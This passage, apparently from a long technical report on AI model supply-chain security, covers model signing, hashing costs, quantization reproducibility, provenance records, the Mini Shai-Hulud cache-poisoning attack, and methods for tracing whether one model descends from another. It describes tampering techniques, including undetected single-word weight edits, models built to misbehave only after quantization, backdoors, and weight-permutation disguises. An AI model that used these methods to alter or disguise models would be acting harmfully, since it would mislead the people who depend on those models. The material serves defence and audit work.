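If the impostor had copied Heron-8B without changes, along with Alder Lab's original signature, every check would pass, and should, because the files would be Alder Lab's even though they came from an impostor's page. This is why the Coalition for Secure AI says that signing stops a hub or other distributor from altering a model unnoticed.

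### Old, missing and outdated checks

A model can pass every check and still be the wrong one. Alder Lab also signed version 1, which may have a flaw that version 2 fixes. An attacker who controls the storage can serve version 1 with its genuine signature. Kliukovkin designed a verification step for KServe, an open-source platform that runs models on clusters of servers. He points out that trusting a signer means trusting everything it ever signed, including its other models, so his design compares the model's name, and its version if there is one, with what the operator expects. The design leaves open how a system should learn that a newer version exists.

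A missing signature needs the same response as an invalid one. Anyone who can replace a model on a server can also delete the signature next to it, so a program that accepts unsigned models doesn't stop such an attacker. In Kliukovkin's design, the model does not start if the signature is missing, if the verifier crashes or if the verifier cannot reach the certificates it relies on. He accepts that this lets an attacker with access to the storage stop the service from starting. He describes a mode that only records a warning as a temporary aid for moving old systems over, with no security value.

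The timing of the check also matters, because files can change afterwards. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Kliukovkin's design checks once, when the service starts. He acknowledges that another program with access to the same folder could alter the weights after that, and that restarting only the model server does not repeat the check.

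### How long hashing takes

Checking before every use is practical only if hashing is fast enough. The time is the model's size divided by the read speed or the hashing speed, whichever is slower. A processor core that hashes 2 GB per second takes 200 seconds to hash a 400 GB model if the disk can keep up. If the disk reads only 125 MiB per second, like the cloud disk in Kliukovkin's tests, the check takes about 51 minutes, and a faster processor would not help. On a fast enough disk, four cores hashing different shards would finish in about 50 seconds.

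The program can avoid most of this extra time by hashing the data as it downloads. Kliukovkin measured this with 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each.

| Method | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 2,220 seconds |
| Hashing during the download | 2,220 seconds |
| Hashing in a separate pass afterwards | 3,407 seconds |

Hashing in a separate pass added 53%, because the machine had to read the whole model back from disk. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, too little to distinguish from noise.

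That check covers a download, but not a model that is already on a fast disk and loads many times a day. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that hashing on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage for models of a terabyte or more. One remedy is to hash on the graphics processors (GPUs) that will run the model. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, built a system that does this as the weights arrive in the GPU's memory. They cite an intern's sabotage of models inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a reason to check before each use and not only on delivery.

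Ordinary SHA-256 works through a file in sequence because each step needs the result of the previous one. It therefore makes poor use of a GPU, which is fast because it does thousands of operations at once. Sentry instead builds a Merkle tree: it cuts the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes them in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. As with an ordinary hash, changing any bit of the weights changes the final value.

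Gan and Ghodsi compared hashing on a graphics card with hashing on a 64-core processor, using five models of up to 1.6 billion weights. Their fastest version was between 11 and 269 times faster than the processor, depending on the model and hash function. The largest speedup came with SHA-3 on the largest model, GPT2-XL, which took up to 26 seconds to hash on the processor. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the speedup on the same card was at most 30 times. Signing took another 9 milliseconds. Their fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler version that first copied the weights into one block needed as much extra memory as the model itself.

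A large user would see smaller gains than these. The baseline hashed the model sequentially, so a program that spread the shards over the processor's 64 cores would have closed part of the gap. The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested occupied 8.6 GB, and holding a 400 GB model would take at least nine GPUs like theirs. Sentry also runs only on NVIDIA's GPUs, although they got identical hashes on the four types they tried.

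For this kind of check, a publisher has to sign the final value of the Merkle tree as well as the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, because the two differ. Unless Alder Lab had done so, Pellworth could not compare the tree's value with the manifest. The GPU's check also covers only the weights, so Pellworth would still have to hash the tokenizer, the configuration and any code in the usual way.

### When the hashes differ and nothing is wrong

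A file's hash depends on its exact bytes, so many harmless operations change it. If someone repackages Heron-8B's three shards as five smaller ones, every weight keeps its value, but each new shard has a different header, and none of them matches Alder Lab's manifest. The index also has new entries. Converting the weights to another format also changes the hashes, because the new format arranges the same numbers differently and stores different information around them.

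A user who has both copies can settle these cases by comparing the tensors one by one. Without the original files, the simplest course is to download Alder Lab's release, verify it, and repackage it locally.

Quantization is harder, because it changes the numbers. Most people who run models on their own computers use quantized files in the GGUF format, which the programs llama.cpp and Ollama read, and the person who made the file is usually not the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could repeat the quantization and get the same file. They write the quantized file as

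Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here T is the quantization program and W the original weights. The recipe θ sets the precision for each tensor, C is calibration data about which weights matter most, and M covers the tokenizer and other non-weight parts. E is the environment, including the program version, compiler and processor type.

In August 2026, researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable files. None recorded enough information to pass the researchers' test, and all of them omitted the environment. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were publicly available.

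The environment matters because of rounding. The program stores each small block of weights as low-precision whole numbers and a shared scale, and it searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy. On some processors the compiler merges a multiplication and the addition after it into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Where two scales are almost equally good, that difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the block's bytes. Both results are legitimate and equally good. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, a compiler setting that prevents the merging changed a standard measure of prediction quality from 10.744 to 10.750, where lower is better. With that setting, the two types of computer tested produced identical files.

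Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories whose publisher had released the original weights and the calibration data. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one file. When they also supplied the compiler setting and the exact precision of each tensor, seven matched on an Intel-type processor. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it. They also could not recreate the calibration data from its published source, and using their own version changed 141 of one model's 335 tensors. A publisher that wants others to reproduce its files therefore has to supply the exact calibration file.

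Accepting a file that almost matches the published one is risky, even though honest differences are tiny. Liu and Tsai found that a checker who doesn't know the environment would have to tolerate changes to up to 0.2% of the weights. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, that would let an attacker make about two million small, randomly placed edits. A deliberate attacker needs far fewer. By slightly changing the stored weights for a single word, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

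If Pellworth signs its 4-bit file, users can again check that the file is intact and that Pellworth released it, but not whether it is a faithful conversion of the weights that Alder Lab signed. The simplest fix is for Alder Lab to quantize the model and sign the result itself. Otherwise, Pellworth has to publish a signed record of its inputs and settings, and someone else has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

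Repeating a quantization exactly can't expose a fault in the source model. Researchers have built models that behave well at full precision but badly after being quantized without tampering, and repeating the quantization would reproduce the bad behaviour.

### Who signs models

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, making NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. Signed models carry a badge on the website, and users can also verify them independently with the model-signing library and NVIDIA's certificate. NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the certificate from the same service that supplies the models, so someone who took control of the service could replace both. A careful user would save the certificate and compare it with later copies.

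NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so its signature badge shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released. NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A user who wants to know whether those files are also the ones Meta released needs evidence from Meta.

IBM signs all the checkpoints of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. Because IBM, not Hugging Face, makes the signatures, an intruder at Hugging Face could not alter a signed checkpoint without invalidating its signature.

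Google has tried a design that requires less work from publishers. In OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Google and Kaggle describe a prototype in which the hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. The study describes Kaggle in one place as a hub that has integrated the format, but elsewhere as the site of an experiment, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle routinely signs models.

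Automatic signing would make signatures common, but impostors such as Open-OSS would get them too. OpenSSF suggests that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account, but this is true only for users who check the signer's name.

Figures for the share of signed models on Hugging Face are old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined 63,182 model repositories and found signed commits in 132 of them (0.21%). Commit signing, in which a contributor signs a change to the repository with a personal key, is older than OMS signing and works differently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that outsiders could rarely check commit signatures themselves because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. The researchers had to rely on the verdict shown on Hugging Face's website. Both studies predate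 OMS, so neither measures how many models now have OMS signatures.

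## Checking the records of how a model was made

A signature on Heron-Tenancy-8B-Q4 can show that Pellworth released the files, but not how Pellworth made them. Finding that out requires a record of the process, and most models on Hugging Face have an unsigned record or none.

### Model cards and the base-model field

Hugging Face uploaders can describe a model's origin mainly in the text of the model card and in the machine-readable base_model field. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on the site, found a card for 67% of them. The median card had 238 words.

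The base_model field, which names a model's parent, is usually blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, found a base_model tag on 29.6% of 1.9 million models and a declared training dataset on 7.1%. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on a storage system for model files, found information about a model's family in 25.8% of the 2.75 million repositories on the hub in March 2026. Even among the most-downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none, and outside the most-downloaded 40%, more than 88% had none. Some of these blanks are correct, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare.

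Counting wrong entries is harder, because it requires knowing each model's true parent from another source. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares weights to check the base_model field, so they could not use that field as the answer key when they tested the tool. They used only 15 models, whose publishers had confirmed the parents in documents such as technical reports and release notes. *TensorDex* reports that users frequently copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the link to the true parent.

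When a model card's base_model field is blank, the rest of the card sometimes names the parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models whose cards had lost the field. A simple program listed the model names in the rest of each card. The list included the right parent in 54.3% of cases, and when it was listed, it was nearly always first. On a scale where 1 means that the right parent always comes first, the program scored about 0.55, and so did a more elaborate method that guesses a parent from the pattern of links between models on the hub. Combining the two raised the score to 0.83.

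A guess about a model's parent based on its card helps in deciding which two sets of weights to compare, but it is weak evidence of descent because the uploader wrote the card. If the card and the metadata field name the same parent, they may both repeat one person's mistake. A disagreement is more informative, since at least one of them must be wrong or incomplete.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components. Pellworth's would include Heron-8B, the tenancy questions, the licence and the training software. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software, and both have started to add fields for models and datasets. A company that keeps these lists can search them for every product that uses Heron-8B, which it can't easily do with model cards.

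A bill of materials can't contain more information than its source. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a free generator from OWASP, a software-security group, on 97,940 Hugging Face models. The generator reads a model's repository, writes a CycloneDX file and scores its completeness out of 100. Every file contained the required fields, which are only the minimum needed to form a valid file and identify the model, but the files often lacked information about limitations, safety risks and environmental impact.

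The study covered only models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the hub, and the rest are probably worse documented. The score measures only whether a field is filled in, so a false dataset name counts as much as a true one. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that bills of materials for AI will remain theoretical until someone finds a reliable way to recover the missing data.

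Anyone who handles an unsigned list of a model's components can change it. According to C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker can replace both a component and its listed checksum. Some newer tools sign the list and write it during training instead of reconstructing it later. Erfan and colleagues describe one, AIBoMGen, that records the datasets, software environment and file hashes as the model trains.

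### What an in-toto attestation contains

AIBoMGen uses in-toto, the format OpenSSF Model Signing uses for its manifests. The two main parts of an in-toto statement are the subject (the files it concerns) and the predicate (what the signer claims about them). As with a manifest, a signed envelope holds the statement.

Here is a shortened statement that Pellworth might sign for its model. In a real record, the two type fields would hold web addresses and the hashes would be longer.

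```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement, v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "heron-tenancy-8b-q4.gguf",
      "digest": { "sha256": "3fa9…d210" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {
        "training": "LoRA, 3 passes",
        "quantization": "4-bit" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "Heron-8B v2 manifest",
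          "digest": { "sha256": "b80c…41e7" } },
        { "name": "tenancy-questions.jsonl",
          "digest": { "sha256": "6d12…a95f" } },
        { "name": "training-container",
          "digest": { "sha256": "f7e4…0c38" } } ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "Pellworth training server" },
      "metadata": {
        "startedOn": "2026-08-03T09:12:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-08-03T20:47:00Z" }
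    }
  }
}
```

**_type** gives the version of the statement format.

**subject** identifies the model file. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* has programs match subjects by hash alone and makes the name optional. A renamed copy of Pellworth's file therefore still matches, while an altered file with the original name doesn't. A subject can include hashes from several hash functions, and one match is enough, so the producer and the checker have to agree on which functions to accept. Otherwise, an attacker could exploit the weakest one.

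**predicateType** indicates what kind of claim follows. Pellworth could sign a second statement about the same file with a different type, such as one reporting a malware scan.

**externalParameters** lists the settings that Pellworth chose for the run.

**resolvedDependencies** lists the inputs. The first hash is of Alder Lab's manifest for Heron-8B, so a user can compare it with the manifest that Alder Lab signed. The hash identifies the base model much more precisely than a name in the base_model field, which could refer to any version. Users can't check the second hash, because Pellworth doesn't publish its questions, but an auditor who later gets access to the data can use the hash to test whether Pellworth is showing the same file. The third hash covers the container, a package of all the software that the training used.

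**builder** names the system that ran the job, and **metadata** gives its start and end times.

In the example, one statement covers the LoRA training, the merge and the quantization, so an insider could swap the merged weights just before quantization and the record would still list the right inputs and the right final file. Pellworth could detect this by signing a separate statement for each step. The merged model's hash would then appear as the output of the merge and the input of the quantization, and a swap would make the two hashes differ.

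As with any signature, the format doesn't guarantee that the contents are true. If Pellworth had trained on client files, it could still give that dataset a valid hash and a harmless name. If it had started from a stranger's altered copy of Heron-8B, it could still enter the hash of Alder Lab's manifest, either deliberately or because an engineer mixed up two folders.

### Who writes the record: the SLSA build levels

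A record is more credible if the people who might want to falsify it can't write it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification for software builds, grades build systems partly on this basis. SLSA's *Build* track defines four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | The build platform automatically generates a record, which may be unsigned and incomplete | Catches honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
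| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Exposes changes made after the build |
| L3 | The platform also keeps runs from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Resists tampering during the build |

A record that a Pellworth engineer typed up after training would not reach even L1. At L2 the platform signs the record, but a developer who can influence the job may still be able to corrupt it. According to SLSA (2026), users have to trust each developer at L2, while at L3 they trust the platform. A checker can't tell the level from a valid signature, and needs to know how the platform works.

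### Mini Shai-Hulud

In May 2026, a software attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud produced malicious versions of TanStack packages that carried valid signed records. TanStack is a set of JavaScript libraries that developers download from the npm registry. *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of GitHub's security advisory in the OSV vulnerability database, reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes on 11 May. The malware stole cloud credentials and access keys from anyone who installed it. It also republished other packages that its victims maintained, and SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

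The attacker published the packages to npm without stealing a long-lived signing key or editing TanStack's release procedure. They proposed a code change from their own copy of the project. An automated job ran the proposed code with the project's privileges, and the code planted malicious files in a cache that other jobs shared. When TanStack's genuine release job next ran, it loaded those files. The malicious code then searched the machine's memory for the short-lived token that identified the job, and used it to publish the packages.

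The same token allowed the attacker to sign through Sigstore. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the security company StepSecurity described the packages as carrying valid SLSA Build Level 3 records. The SLSA project confirms that the signatures were valid but disputes the level. According to the project, npm's records reach only Level 2, and the attack depended on one job altering another's cache and on build code reading the signing credentials, both of which Level 3 forbids. GitHub's advisory supports the account of the attack route, including that the attacker used TanStack's legitimate publishing identity and left the release workflow unmodified.

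The signed records correctly listed a GitHub-hosted machine as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source, and the release workflow on the main branch as the process. They did not cover whether the machine was running the code the developers intended, or whether the workflow's own publishing step had released the packages. Both release runs had failed, and the malware published the packages anyway.

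A user who checked the signature, the repository and the expected builder would therefore have accepted the malware. SLSA suggests watching for packages published during failed runs, which would have exposed this attack within minutes, but a careful attacker could avoid detection by letting the run succeed. An independent party could also rebuild the package from the same source on separate machines and compare the files. They would have differed, because the rebuild would not have used the poisoned cache.

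The attack was on software packages, but a training job can have the same weakness. If Pellworth's job loads its libraries from a shared cache and signs the finished model with a token in memory, an attacker who poisons the cache can alter the weights and sign them as Pellworth.

### C2PA's guidance for models

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops signed labels, called Content Credentials, mainly for images and video. Its AI guidance also applies them to models, datasets and training software. Each label can list ingredients, the earlier files used to make the current one, and each ingredient can have its own label. A model's label normally goes in a separate file because the model file has no place for it.

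C2PA recommends that a fine-tuned model list two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Pellworth's label would therefore list Heron-8B and the tenancy questions, and a user could follow the Heron-8B entry to Alder Lab's label. An adapter has the same two ingredients. When someone uses an adapter to generate a picture, the picture's label can list the adapter as a fine-tuned model, but then the reader has to know that it can't run without its base. The label can instead list the adapter and the base as two models used together, which is clearer but repeats information.

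The guidance doesn't cover everything a specification for models would need. It has no section on merging or quantization, and C2PA has not yet settled how to describe several models working together. One of its examples hashes a model's parameter file with SHA-1. Since 2017, researchers have been able to build two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so Pellworth should use SHA-256, as C2PA's other examples do.

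### A release gate that checks the records

A signed record protects a user only if someone checks it before using the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic check that a model must pass before a company uses it for training, fine-tuning or deployment.

The gate uses two sets of claims. The training claims are signed in-toto statements, tied to the model's hash, that cover the data, code, software environment, settings, chips and run times. The release claims come as a CycloneDX file and describe what is in the download and how to use it safely. They cover its file format, any code it contains, scan and test results, and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

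When a model arrives, the gate does the following:

1. It checks that the claims and the files have the expected formats, and enforces safe loading. A pickle file, which can run code as it loads, would fail here.
2. It verifies any Sigstore signatures and in-toto statements that came with the model.
3. It scans the software packages and the parts of the files that could hide code.
4. For a high-risk model, it can also use reports from monitoring tools that the company already runs, such as an attempt to contact an outside server.
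5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and writes a record of the decision for auditors.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model and tokenizer that have no signer's identity and are in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines them and lists what is missing, so the team can convert the files to a safer format or ask the publisher for a signature. If the team loads the model in an isolated test environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

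The paper is a four-page proposal, and the gate has not yet been tested. It outlines three tests, on a hijacked software package, a collection of malicious files found on Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. Each test would measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. This share would not show on its own whether the gate stops an attack, since a rule can fire while the model still gets through. The tests would also record the gate's final decisions, the delay, and how often the gate wrongly stops harmless models.

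The number of quarantined models could be the main practical problem. The gate doesn't depend on signed records, but it quarantines models with too little evidence. Since three quarters of the models on Hugging Face don't even have a declared family, a strict gate would quarantine a large share of what a company downloads. Staff would have to examine each case or grant an exception, and frequent exceptions would weaken the gate. Tan and colleagues intend to measure how often this happens.

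The gate would also have trouble with an attack like Mini Shai-Hulud. The signatures and statements would pass the second step, so only the scan or the monitoring tools could detect the attack. Neither would be likely to detect altered weights, and according to the paper, static analysis can't fully detect subtle backdoors.

### What the record of a long training run leaves out

Pellworth's training took less than a day and had three main inputs. Alder Lab's run for Heron-8B might have taken months, with many restarts, and recording it is much harder.

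SLSA's strictest level requires that nothing influence a build except its declared inputs. When a training job resumes after a crash, the last checkpoint is one of its inputs, so the record of the resumed job has to include that checkpoint's hash. Otherwise, someone could alter the checkpoint during the interruption without contradicting the record. C2PA recommends treating each saved checkpoint as a separate model whose ingredients are the previous checkpoint and the training data.

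Hashing the checkpoints would take little time compared with training. For example, a 90-day run that saves a 400 GB checkpoint every four hours produces 540 of them. At 200 seconds each on one processor core, hashing them all takes 30 hours, under 2% of the run's length. Hashing 60 TB of training text at the same speed takes a little over eight hours.

It is harder to show that the model trained on the hashed data. During a long run, software may filter documents, mix sources in changing proportions, shuffle them, and stream some from elsewhere. The hash of a stored dataset covers none of these steps. C2PA warns that an attacker can poison a model without changing any document, by changing how the data is divided or the order in which the model trains on it. To cover this, Alder Lab would have to hash each batch the training program reads and record every change to the program that selects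 the data.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and quantization to each answer the model gives. The proposal is not a standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

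For the data, Sharif proposes hashing each document and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree, as Sentry does with blocks of weights. The developer signs the tree's final value and can later prove that a document was in the collection, without revealing the other documents, by supplying the hashes needed to recompute that value. In the draft's example of 15 million documents, the proof needs at most 24 hashes.

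The tree can provide a short proof that a document was included, but not that one was left out. To check Pellworth's claim that it trained on no client files, an auditor would have to examine the whole collection. Pellworth could also have trained on a second collection that it never hashed. In the draft's example record, one field marks all the documents as licensed and another gives the number of suspected poisoned documents as zero. The signature prevents anyone from changing these entries later, but a reader still has to trust whoever made the checks.

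For quantization, the draft suggests recording how far each layer's weights moved and rejecting the model if the change exceeds a limit. This would catch crude tampering, but it would probably miss models that turn harmful when someone quantizes them honestly, because their rounding errors are ordinary. It could also miss very small edits like Liu and Tsai's.

Engineers may also change a long training run partway through by returning to an earlier checkpoint, lowering the learning rate or removing a faulty data source. A record that lists only the starting settings would omit these changes. Records may also lack details about the machines used. SLSA is drafting a separate track that would record how the build machine's disk image was made, how the platform deployed it and what hardware it ran on.

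These gaps also affect Pellworth's model. Its statement includes the hash of Alder Lab's manifest, and if Alder Lab published no training record, the chain of records ends at that manifest.

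## Comparing weights to see whether one model descends from another

Pellworth's signed statement names Heron-8B as the parent, but the only evidence it gives is Pellworth's word. An analyst with both models' files can test the claim by comparing their weights, while one who can only query a model has to work from its answers.

### Why a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent

Two labs that train the same architecture from scratch on the same text normally start from different random weights, and training does not bring the two sets of weights close together. One reason is that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so unit 7 in one model may have the same function as unit 3,012 in the other. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the parent model's weights only slightly.

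The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. A program writes out each model's weights as one long list and treats the list as a direction in space. For lists a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random lists of n numbers centred on zero typically score within about 1/√n of zero, which is 0.0002 for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

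*HuRef* (2023), by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with ten models made from it and four models of the same size that Meta or other teams had trained separately.

| Model | Relation to LLaMA-7B | Cosine similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Fine-tuned | 99.91% |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned | 99.80% |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Further training in Chinese, with added vocabulary | 99.68% |
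| LLaMA-2 | Trained separately by Meta | 1.51% |
| OpenLLaMA | Trained separately | 1.16% |
| InternLM | Trained separately | 0.28% |

All ten descendants scored above 99.5%, and none of the four separate models scored above 1.51%. If fine-tuning adds a change perpendicular to the original weight vector and r times as long, the similarity is 1/√(1 + r²). Alpaca's 99.91% then corresponds to a change about 4% as long as the original vector.

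Rounding to 4 bits has a similar effect. Suppose Pellworth's training changed Heron-8B's weights by 4% and rounding changed them by another 8%. The combined change would be about 9%, and after converting the 4-bit values back to ordinary numbers, an analyst would still find a similarity of 0.996.

A high score doesn't show which model came first, or whether either descends from the other. Alpaca and Vicuna were both fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, and their scores against it imply a score of at least 99.4% against each other. An analyst who had never heard of LLaMA might mistake one for the parent of the other. Release dates or earlier checkpoints can show which came first.

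Architecture and tokenizer are much weaker evidence. OpenLLaMA copies LLaMA's architecture, but its weights have almost nothing in common with LLaMA's. Models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all use the same main building blocks. Developers also borrow tokenizers. StableLM and Pythia both use GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, although neither model's weights come from the other. A developer can also extend or replace the tokenizer of a copied model, so a different vocabulary does not show that the weights are original.

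### Disguised weights

Someone who wants to hide that a model is a copy could try to train it to be less similar to its parent. Zeng and colleagues repeated Alpaca's fine-tuning with an added penalty for resembling LLaMA-7B. As the similarity fell, the model's average score on eight standard tests soon dropped to the level of guessing.

Reordering the weights is much easier and does no damage. If someone shuffles the units in the middle of a layer and moves each unit's connections along with it, the layer computes exactly what it did before, but the cosine similarity drops sharply because the weights are in a different order. The attention part of a layer uses the matrices W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so one can replace W_Q with W_Q C and W_Kᵀ with C⁻¹W_Kᵀ, for any invertible matrix C, without changing the model's output. One can also reorder the dimensions of the word embeddings,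 the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and adjust every later matrix to fit.

*HuRef* gets around all three by comparing products in which the disguise cancels. One of them is

X̂ W_Q W_Kᵀ X̂ᵀ

where X̂ holds the embeddings of a chosen set of tokens. If P is the matrix that reorders the embedding dimensions, the disguised model gives

(X̂P)(PᵀW_Q C)(C⁻¹W_KᵀP)(PᵀX̂ᵀ)

and since PPᵀ and CC⁻¹ both equal the identity matrix, everything the copier added disappears. Two similar products cover the rest of the layer. The result's size depends only on the number of tokens, so the method can compare models of different widths. It uses the rarest tokens in a standard collection of text, because later training changes those least, and reads only the last two layers.

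The products were somewhat less stable than the raw weights under heavy retraining. Chinese-Alpaca scored 91.35% against LLaMA-7B using the products and 99.52% using the raw weights. The highest score for a separately trained model was still far lower, at 3.16% for LLaMA-2.

This comparison needs the weights of both models, but *HuRef* also describes how a company can take part without publishing its weights. The company turns the products into a picture of a dog, with similar models giving similar dogs, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that it computed the picture correctly from a committed set of weights. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, 72 college-educated people answered 51 questions each and judged the pictures correctly 94.74% of the time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the image generator sometimes draws similar dogs for unrelated models. The company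 can also prove its model's exact similarity to an open model, which is more useful in a dispute.

Later methods try to put a probability on the result. MDIR, described in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), matches the units of one model to those of the other and then calculates how likely the match would be by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* reports a test value of almost zero for every related pair tried, including pairs in which the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. The same paper traces each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 models to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta cut down to make it.

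### Comparing what happens inside the models

Weights can be hard to compare after pruning, which can change the shape of a model's matrices, or after very long retraining, which can move the weights far from their original values. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. This also requires the model files or the owner's help, because the analyst must run both models and read a layer's output.

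Their method feeds the same 200 or so short texts to both models and records one list of activations per text at a chosen layer. For each model it then builds a 200 by 200 table of how similar that model finds each pair of texts. The score compares the two tables:

CKA(X, Y) = S(X, Y) / √(S(X, X) · S(Y, Y))

Here X and Y are the activations of the two models. S subtracts the average from each table, multiplies the tables entry by entry, and adds up the products. Both tables are the same size even if the models have different widths, and reordering a model's units doesn't change its table.

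With Llama-2-7B as the suspected parent, models made from it scored 0.9585 on average, and unrelated models scored 0.2361. Llemma-7B, which was made by training Llama-2 on 700 billion more tokens, scored 0.9962 with REEF but only 0.2257 with *HuRef*'s products. A 1.3-billion-weight model cut down from Llama-2-7B and then trained further scored 0.9676 with REEF and 0.3512 with *HuRef*'s products. OpenLLaMA and Amber, which share Llama's architecture but were trained on different data, scored low.

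Some of REEF's other results need caution. Zhang and colleagues report that it recognised three large models as sources of Fusechat-7B, a model trained to match the outputs of several others. The three scores, 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991, are identical to those in their table for three pruned versions of Llama, which looks like a copying error. Even if the scores are right, imitating the three models' outputs does not make Fusechat-7B their descendant. A related model, Fusellm-7B, had 0.9997 direct similarity to Llama-2-7B and almost none to the other two models it learned from. REEF scored those two at 0.67 and 0.62, which is too low to count as descent but still too high to dismiss.

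In the table, *HuRef*'s products also failed on a reordered copy of Llama-2-7B, scoring 0.1918, although they scored above 0.98 on reordered copies of Mistral and Qwen. Any reordering that leaves the model's answers unchanged cancels out in the products, so the low score probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues ran that test. When *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of reordering, direct comparison of the weights lost accuracy, while REEF and *HuRef*'s products stayed stable.

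More seriously, *FNF* (2026) found that CKA consistently gives high scores even to clearly unrelated pairs of models. This is plausible, since two capable models trained on much the same internet text may well represent the same sentences as similar. REEF's gap between 0.96 and 0.24 comes from one parent, a handful of unrelated models and one set of questions. When Zhang and colleagues switched from those questions to a collection of toxic sentences, the gap shrank from about 0.8 to 0.5.

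### Fingerprints from the random starting weights

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, look for a trace of a model's random starting weights. They found that even untrained models favour some tokens over others. Given random input, one of their untrained models, with 1.2 billion weights, predicted the same token up to 10% of the time, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Changing the seed, the number that determines those starting weights, changed the token it predicted most often.

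Some of this bias survives training. SeedPrint feeds random vectors to two models and finds the positions in the final hidden layer where each model's average output is highest. It keeps the positions that rank highest in both models and measures how strongly the two models' outputs correlate at each one across the random inputs. It then compares those correlations with ones computed from pure noise, and a p-value below 0.01 counts as a match. The analyst must be able to feed vectors into both models and read the final hidden layer, which in practice means having the weights.

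In a test on small 12-layer models, each of four models matched its own starting weights, with probabilities between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0006. Models with different seeds did not match, even when they were trained on the same data in the same order. The lowest probability for such a pair was 0.035.

Li and colleagues also took a model trained from seed 1000 and continued its training on children's stories or program code. They compared each result with the original, then did the same with a model trained from a different seed, 123. SeedPrint's column gives probabilities, so a low number means a match. The other two columns give similarities.

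| Continued training on | Seed | SeedPrint | REEF | Direct weight similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Same | 0 | 0.759 | 0.999 |
| Stories | Different | 0.943 | 0.658 | 0.332 |
| Code | Same | 0 | 0.557 | 0.585 |
| Code | Different | 0.732 | 0.580 | 0.301 |

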